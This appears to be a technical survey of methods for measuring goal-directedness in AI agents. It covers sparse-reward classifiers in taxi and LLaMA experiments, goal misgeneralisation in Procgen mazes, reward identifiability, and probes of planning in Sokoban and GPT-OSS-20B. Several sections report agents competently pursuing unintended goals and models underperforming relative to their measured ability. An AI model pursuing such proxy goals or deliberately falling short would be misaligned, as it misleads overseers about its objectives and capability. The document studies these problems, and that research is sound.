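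This is the error in a Bellman equation without immediate rewards. They expected it to approach zero for a good agent if γ is close to 1 and near-term rewards hardly matter. It grew during training instead.

They give two interpretations. First, a Bellman equation with zero payoff is a very strong assumption and may not capture what people mean by goal-directedness. Second, the comparison is probably unfair, because the classifiers never rated taxi agents as maximally goal-directed, however long the agents had trained.

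A simpler explanation is that the measured error rises because Q-learning is working. In a correct Q-table, Q(s, a) equals r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), so the measured error is the size of the immediate reward, |r|. If the table starts with zeros, the error also starts at zero, and it approaches the average size of the taxi's rewards as the agent learns. In the 400 states where the agent acts, that average is nearly 4, because four of the six actions give a reward of −1 and the other two usually give −10.

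The check would fail for any agent that receives rewards along the way, however competent it is. Subtracting r inside the bars would give the ordinary Bellman error, which shrinks to zero as the table becomes correct. But that error measures how accurately the agent has learned its rewards, not whether those rewards amount to a goal.

### Small samples and no answer key

Xu and Rivera trained each classifier on 50 sparse and 50 dense policies, minus the roughly 20 that the reported split holds out for testing. They kept only classifiers with a test loss below 0.6, which is not much better than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%.

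Selecting classifiers by their test loss makes that loss look better than it would on fresh policies, but the selection alone is unlikely to have filled the ensemble with useless classifiers. A classifier that has learned nothing and assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% at random needs at least 15 correct answers out of 20 to get a test loss below 0.6, which happens about 2% of the time. The larger worry is that all the classifiers share one small collection of policies, so they can all pick up the same quirks from it. The paper's error bars show how much 30 to 40 classifiers disagree with one another, not how much the results would change with a new set of random rewards.

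Xu and Rivera used tree-search policies in half of the training data to try to stop the classifiers from recognising traces of Q-learning. They report that logistic regression on the policy itself overfitted. They acknowledge that the taxi experiments are inconclusive and put them in an appendix for that reason, but they still cite them in the main discussion as evidence that the definition is measurable.

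The main difficulty is that there is no agreed list of which taxi policies are goal-directed and which are aimless. The researchers therefore compared the ratings with intuition, and they advise against putting much weight on either the successes or the failures. This seems too pessimistic for an environment this small. One could solve for exactly optimal policies under new random rewards and check whether the classifiers label them correctly. For special cases such as shortest-route delivery, one can estimate the ratio by hand.

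The method also didn't work on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. According to the post, sparse rewards then amount to random rewards everywhere and look the same as dense ones. Dividing the states into coarse cells might fix this, but Xu had not tried it.

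No one appears to have replicated the taxi studies. Arghal and colleagues tested their language model differently, giving it a known goal in gridworlds and comparing its moves with those of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. This comparison provides a correct answer for every move, but it measures only how well the model pursues the goal it was given.

### From taxis to a language model

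Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's language model with about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of loss. The dense loss covered the model's prediction of every token in a text, while the sparse loss covered only one or ten tokens, chosen at random. (Part of the paper's description refers to the last tokens, but the code and the results refer to random ones.) They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text.

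To see whether the classifier generalised, they tested it on copies fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of mathematics problems. As expected, it ranked the one-token copies as sparsest, followed by the ten-token copies and then the dense ones. A classifier trained only on ten-token and dense copies also rated the one-token copies as sparser than the ten-token ones. Accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss. Repeating the experiment with a different random seed made little difference.

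This is good evidence that the two kinds of fine-tuning leave different traces, at least in this model, but it is weak evidence about goals. A sparse reward in an MDP makes an agent plan several steps ahead. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, and its prediction doesn't affect what comes next, so it has nothing to plan for.

Averaged over all possible choices of token, the loss on one randomly chosen token equals the dense loss, which is the average loss on all the tokens. Both losses therefore push the model towards the same predictions, but the sparse loss is much noisier. A comparable change in the taxi environment would be to keep the dense rewards and show the agent a random 1% of them in each episode. The classifier may thus have detected how much information the model received during fine-tuning. Xu and Rivera report that the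 classifier became more accurate with more fine-tuning steps, which fits this reading.

Xu and Rivera also tested the one-token classifier on a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They consider DPO sparse because it makes one update for each whole text, and the classifier labelled the model sparse about 66% of the time. In the post, Xu had guessed that models trained this way would not look very coherent. But DPO differs from ordinary fine-tuning in many other ways, and a classifier that tends to label anything unfamiliar as sparse would give the same result. Xu and Rivera call the finding tentative and note that their classifiers may have picked up general features of the fine-tuning process. Fine-tuning more copies with the dense loss on far fewer texts, so that they were trained on as many graded tokens as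 the sparse copies, would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of the amount of training.

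## Tests that change the maze, the goal or the consequences

The taxi classifiers evaluated each policy in one fixed environment. An experimenter who can change the environment can learn more, because two goals that require the same actions in one environment often require different actions in another.

In the two-state example, (stay, stay) and (stay, go) behave differently only when the experimenter places the agent in B. This is why MEG's score for (stay, stay) depended so heavily on the starting states.

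Changing the starting state can't distinguish every pair of goals. One agent may want to be in A, while another only wants to press "stay" in A and "go" in B. Both follow (stay, go) wherever they start. The experimenter can tell them apart by swapping the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" moves the agent and "go" leaves it in place. An agent that wants to be in A, and knows about the swap, will change to (go, stay). The other will keep following (stay, go), which now takes it to B and keeps it there.

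*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases in which two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training setting. An agent that competently pursues the wrong objective is then also optimal for the right one throughout training, so good training results provide no evidence about which objective it has learned.

### Would the system act differently?

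*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

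The smallest example is a grid of three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle that chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens if the experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

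| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that always chooses right is optimal under the original conditions but fails when the cheese moves. A mouse that heads for the side more likely to have the cheese, ignoring the ice, passes that test but fails when the ice reverses most of its moves. Only a mouse that accounts for both the cheese's likely location and the ice chooses correctly in all four rows.

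The method can also distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it cares about its position for its own sake. MEG can't make this distinction, because a policy always scores at least as high for a necessary intermediate step as for the final goal.

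Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic version of these experiments recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals, given certain assumptions, mainly that the agent learns about each change, responds optimally to it and breaks ties in a fixed way. As with MEG, the result depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. The method can also mistake two agents with the same goal for one.

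The requirement that the agent learns about the change is awkward for trained policies, because it generally means that they don't count as agents. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent on its own, but that it is one together with the process that created it. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

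In the two-state example, the frozen policy (stay, go) fails the swap test even if training on a reward for being in A produced it. Retraining after the swap would produce (go, stay), so the training process passes. If the reward had been for the button presses, retraining would produce (stay, go) again. Retraining can therefore distinguish a goal about the world from the tailor-made reward, which no test on the original policy could do.

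This account of where a simple policy's apparent purpose comes from seems sensible, but a developer can't use it to predict what a particular frozen policy will do next. It also fits some policies better than others. A policy that receives a picture of the maze can respond to a moved wall without further training, because the picture shows the change.

Kenton and colleagues present their criterion as an improvement on the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues. They object that a system with a single two-way choice has behaviour too simple to compress, and that a test of actual behaviour may mistake an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock, for an agent. The second objection also applies to the sampling ratio. A coin-tosser that happens to pick (stay, go) gets the same ratio as a trained agent with that policy, and only their histories would distinguish them.

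### Moving the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. The agents played Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, and saw only the pixels on the screen. Except where noted, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

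In one experiment, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Mice trained with larger regions did better, but they still partly relied on location until the region was quite large.

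In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the mouse had to choose between the right shape and the right colour. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Both goals fitted every training level, so neither choice is a mistake under the training reward, but the test showed which goal the network had learned.

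In the keys-and-chests experiment, collecting keys was only a means to the rewarded goal of opening chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key allowed another reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

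A single change to the environment usually leaves more than one explanation for an agent's behavior. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could have learned either to go right or to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the agent's value function, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

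Langosco and colleagues use the Bayesian test to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but the agent hypothesis still predicts its moves better than the device hypothesis does. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated to imitate different kinds of policy. The middle columns show negative log-likelihoods, so lower values mean better predictions.

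| Path | Agents | Devices | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| New start, agent moves at random until it meets the path it has memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The test correctly separates the incompetent policy from the others. It classifies both the misdirected policy and the correct one as agents, and only the probabilities of the individual goals distinguish them. In the first row, even those probabilities don't distinguish them, because "go to this square" and "go to the goal" predict the same moves.

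### Rare levels and later training

Adding a few training levels that separate the goals can change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such levels have to be common enough. They count a level as distinguishing a substitute goal from the true one if some policy that is optimal for the substitute is not optimal for the true goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that only 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training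 that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce this agent, which could do very badly where most levels distinguish the two goals.

To reduce misgeneralisation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. This guarantee requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels and covers only levels that the adversary can create. In their gridworlds, policies trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than policies trained on randomly drawn levels, though the methods did not always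 find the ideal policy.

The same search could test whether a policy pursues a given goal, by looking for the levels where the policy does worst at that goal instead of sampling levels at random. A low worst-case regret would be much stronger evidence than a high average score.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured many more choices like the one involving the yellow gem. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and 96 learned to pursue one target and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of about three million episodes.

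Training never required these agents to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two scores. They call preferences that fit this model "coherent", a looser use of the word than in this report. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

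This rules out mostly cyclical choices, as in the cookie cycle, but it doesn't require a very sophisticated agent. If an agent has one tendency to move towards crosses and another to move towards red things, and the two add together, its choices will fit the model perfectly.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem and the line. Both groups used convolutional networks, so a general bias in such networks can't explain both results, and the particular shapes and colours probably matter. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that the new target lacked. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Someone who knows only the latest training reward may therefore predict an agent's choices badly.

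### A language model in the maze

Arghal and colleagues applied changes of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that was not trained in the grid by reinforcement learning. It gets its goal from a prompt that shows the grid as text, marks the agent, the walls and the goal, and asks for the next move on a shortest path. The study therefore measures how well the model pursues a goal it has just been given, whereas Langosco and colleagues wanted to know which goal training had instilled.

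The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of walls, from open rooms to mazes without loops. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density and ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended after 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest path. All of the model's moves were optimal in open rooms, but only 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes.

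Arghal and colleagues then altered the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the success rate or the share of optimal moves. They conclude that the model responds to the structure of the task and not to incidental features of the grid.

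Testing for an overall shift in performance after reflection can miss a directional bias. If the model plays badly whenever the goal is on the left, reflection makes some grids harder for it and others easier. When the original grids have no preferred direction, these effects cancel, however strong the bias is. It would be more informative to measure how much the result for each grid changed and compare this with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

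The experiments with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Removing the door cuts the link between the means and the end, much as handing out cheese by coin toss does. The key could still distract the model, but the model usually left it alone, as expected of an agent that pursues keys only to open doors. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, kept collecting keys.

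Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key. Arghal and colleagues say that the key lowered the success rate, but the difference is only about four percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The preference for the route with the key is more convincing, provided the model didn't already favor that route when the key was absent.

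They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Marking the useless object with a letter that the prompt doesn't explain would help separate the influence of the prompt from that of the training data.

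### Maps and plans inside the model

A move can be wrong in the real grid but right in the grid as the model represents it. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers meant to extract information from a network's internal activations. A probe classified each square as agent, goal, wall or open space, using activations from the last few tokens before the model began to reason.

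A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It rarely missed the agent or the goal, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as well. Its top prediction for either was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It located walls less clearly. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% in activations from after the reasoning, perhaps because the map matters less once the model has chosen a move.

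The next step was to work out the best moves on each decoded map and compare them with what the model did.

| Side of the grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

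The average of the last column is 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance, particularly in open grids, where two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. They don't compare the decoded maps with maps that contain random errors of the same size.

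The true grid also predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. Arghal and colleagues report the reverse statistic in an appendix: of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid at size 7 and 61.1% at size 15. Combining these figures with the table shows that, on the smallest grids, moves that were optimal on only one of the two maps were optimal on the true grid more than six times as often as on the decoded map. On the largest grids, the two cases were about equally common. Many of the errors in the decoded maps therefore probably come from the probe.

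They suggest that the probe loses information because it must name one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidates for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. Some increase would occur with any map, since more candidates make more moves count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66.49% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but real paths contain many straight stretches, so repeating one likely direction would be a fairer comparison.

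Reading a map from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a version of the grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer is nearly the same as copying in a different answer. Neither result shows that the decoded map guides the choice, though the broader case for looking inside a network doesn't depend on this experiment.

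### Unable or not trying

Arghal and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that an agent may fail because it has the wrong objective, misunderstands the situation or can't work out the right actions, and that these causes can look alike to an observer. Everitt and colleagues separate ability from effort by testing the same skill in different tasks. If a model can do a subtask in isolation but does it worse within a larger task, lack of ability does not fully explain the worse performance.

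In the simplest block-building task used by Everitt and colleagues, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it helps to measure several times. To simulate the model's best possible performance, Everitt and colleagues add the errors it made when estimating single blocks to the true heights in the tower task, and a simulated builder picks the two blocks that appear tallest.

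For example, suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 6 cm high. A random pair makes a tower of 16.7 cm on average. If the simulated builder's towers average 18.9 cm and the model's average 18 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (18 − 16.7)/(18.9 − 16.7), or about 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues ran each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of their simulated performance, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough to a full score that the shortfall might be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure more than once, but it measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers.

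The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Conversation length did not explain the drop in performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of the ability estimated in the simulation.

The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the small tasks. A model that underperforms equally on the small tasks and the full task will seem less able than it is, so its score will be too high. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim quite effectively.

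One could do the same with the mazes by asking GPT-OSS-20B where the agent and the goal are, or whether a given square is a wall, and then simulating a planner that makes the same errors. If the model navigated worse than this planner, misreading the grid could not fully explain its wrong moves. One would still have to test separately how well it plans a route on a grid it has read correctly.

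## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Changing the environment rules out some goals, but other differences between goals never show up in behaviour. The simplest cases are reward functions that have the same optimal policies.

### Rewards with the same optimal policies

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every transition reward, produces such functions. In the two-state example, suppose again that the self-loop at B has reward 1, every other transition has reward 0, and γ = 0.9. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20 changes the rewards as follows.

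| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −20 | 8.1 | −11.9 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent loses 1 for every step it stays in B, but its optimal policy is still (go, stay) because it earns a large bonus for arriving in B and would lose even more by leaving. Shaping lowers both Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the gap between the two actions is still 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B.

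When γ = 0.9, the two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with these states, so they are the same goal for predicting what an optimal agent will do. At γ = 0.99, their optimal policies differ. The policy (go, stay) is still optimal under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, the small loss for staying in B now adds up to 100, which is more than the penalty for leaving, so (stay, go) is optimal.

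*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, given unlimited amounts of each. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best. The two-state example has four transition rewards, but knowing that (go, stay) is optimal fixes only the signs of two numbers, the gap in A and the gap in B.

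An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that always acts optimally. If it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ) and the observer knows β, the frequency of each mistake gives the difference in Q between the best action and the mistaken one. In the two-state example, the observer then knows both differences exactly, and the four rewards can vary only through the two potentials, apart from rewards for transitions that can't happen. This works only if the observer has the right model of the agent's mistakes.

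Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every remaining candidate gives the same result for the intended use. An observer who wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any of them. Using the reward in a different environment is riskier. They prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, such behavioural data can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the transitions have changed.

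Swapping the effects of the two buttons shows why. Before the swap, pressing "stay" in A never led to B, so the observer could not infer the reward for that transition from any behaviour. After the swap, all four possible transitions are new. The observer can predict what the agent will do only by assuming something about its rewards, for instance that they depend on where the agent ends up and not on which button it pressed.

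### Goals and flawed pursuit

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns π for any input.

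These are some of the pairs that produce (go, stay):

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 for being in B |
| Takes the worst action | 1 for being in A |
| Returns (go, stay) whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going in A and for staying in B |

A planner that always does the worst thing for the opposite reward behaves the same as a competent agent in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments can't show which one it is. Someone who wants to help the agent would do very different things depending on which one it is.

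Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward does little to rule out the degenerate pairs in the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Kosoy does. A short program can compute the policy from any pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another can compute the degenerate pairs from the policy. In any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its negative.

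They also argue that the pair most people would consider correct for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For example, it would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. This argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might well contain something like real goals and real biases. Even then, the reversed pair would remain a problem, because "takes the worst action" is as short as "takes the best action" in the table.

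Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that behaviour can't supply, about what counts as roughly rational or as a likely goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred with a few such assumptions. They simulated twelve kinds of agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and impulsive ones, in 14-by-14 gridworlds, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planner while inferring their rewards. All versions of the method assumed that an agent plans the same way in every gridworld. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

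| Further assumption | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent errs at random, less often when errors cost more | 79.7% |
| The agent's rewards are known in some of the gridworlds | 89.5% |
| The agent's planner is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| None | 2.6% |

So fairly mild assumptions can determine the split, at least for simulated agents. Without them, the method still predicted behaviour but failed to infer rewards. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, the version with no further assumption predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, while the version that started near optimality predicted 63.6%. The first version predicted better even though the rewards it inferred were nearly useless, as the impossibility result allows.

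Assuming particular kinds of bias also helps. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and impulsiveness together from movements in a gridworld. A few actions often fit several explanations, and people asked to explain the same movements gave a similar range.

The tests in small MDPs all fix the planner in advance. The final-state test assumes an optimal agent, and the sampling ratio assumes an optimal or near-optimal one. When a test relaxes this assumption, the agent's goal becomes ambiguous again. MEG gives the same score to a mouse that seeks cheese and one that flees it, and the Bayesian test with an unrestricted error rate can't distinguish an agent that wants A from one that wants B and always errs.

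### The lookup table and the planner

Two systems can also produce the same policy in different ways. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, but most people would call only the first goal-directed.

A purely behavioural test can't distinguish between two systems with the same policy, because its only input is a policy or a sample of actions. This applies to the final-state test, the Bayesian test, MEG and the sampling ratio. It also applies to Kosoy's measure, which doesn't depend on the program the system actually runs.

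Shah's players behave differently when someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player adapts, while the table still lists the moves that used to win. But a larger table, with a separate entry for each position under each set of rules, would match the searching player again. A large enough table can therefore match the searching player in any fixed set of situations, but the table grows very quickly with the number of features that describe a situation. Thirty yes-or-no features already require more than a billion entries. If a system of modest size acts sensibly across that many combinations, it is probably computing its actions in some way, though not necessarily by planning.

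There is a good case that the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't matter for risk. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares says in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that threw out its oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in. Learning that a lookup table produced this behaviour would not make anyone in the machine's way safer.

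This definition may be too broad. A language model that can list a way round every obstacle would qualify once connected to suitable machinery, even though it does nothing until someone makes a request. The outcome it steers towards depends on that request, so it seems more natural to attribute the goal to the model and user together.

The argument that the mechanism does matter is that it helps predict what a system will do in untested situations. An observer who knew what the system would do in every possible situation would learn nothing more about the danger from its inner workings, but in practice observers see only a small sample of its behaviour. In a new situation, a lookup table with no matching entry will probably do something useless, while a planner may find a new route to the same goal, including one its designers tried to block.

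### Planning inside a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports such evidence for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network trained on 250 million moves without an explicit model of the game. Its activations form a grid that matches the 8-by-8 board, and it updates them several times before each move.

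They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps in the same way. The probes predicted much better from the network's activations than from the board itself, so the network, rather than the probes, had probably done most of the computation needed for these predictions.

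The probes' outputs, drawn on the board, show routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first forms a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Forcing the agent to wait for five steps made the decoded plans more accurate.

For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for the desired direction to those at the start of the long route. A trial succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size instead.

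| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than showing that a probe can read a plan. The experimenters blocked one route and marked only the start of another, and the network completed the rest of the second route and solved the level. Random vectors also succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied greatly between sets, so some disruptions alone seem to divert the agent. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs. Neither point comes close to explaining the results for the agent's route, but the result for boxes in the first layer is less secure.

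In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar network has individual channels, each a grid of activations, that directly represent future moves in one direction. Erasing what 59 such path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The drop was still 41.3% when they erased the same number of path channels, 37, chosen at random.

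They also found how the network builds its plans. Some of its weights extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, so they contain part of a model of how moves change positions. Negative activations at obstacles spread back along a route and erase it, which lets another route replace it. Strengthening the extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. A lookup table has no corresponding parts. Four other separately trained networks had similar channels and weights.

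Finding a planner doesn't settle what goal it serves. The mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese might have planned its route well. Finding a planner also doesn't settle whether a behaviour reflects a goal or a flaw. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, and describe this as a preference for turning only when the way ahead is blocked. It could equally be a shortcut in the planner, unrelated to the network's goal.

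### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no test, behavioural or internal, measures goal-directedness objectively. They start from Dennett's view, which underlies most behavioural tests, that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it successfully predicts the system's behaviour. On this view, several attributions can be equally justified, and there is no further fact about which goal the system really has.

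The next step in the argument is that looking inside the system would not help. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse may look for cheese while representing only something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that mice can apparently learn how far they have progressed through a task without representing its end point.

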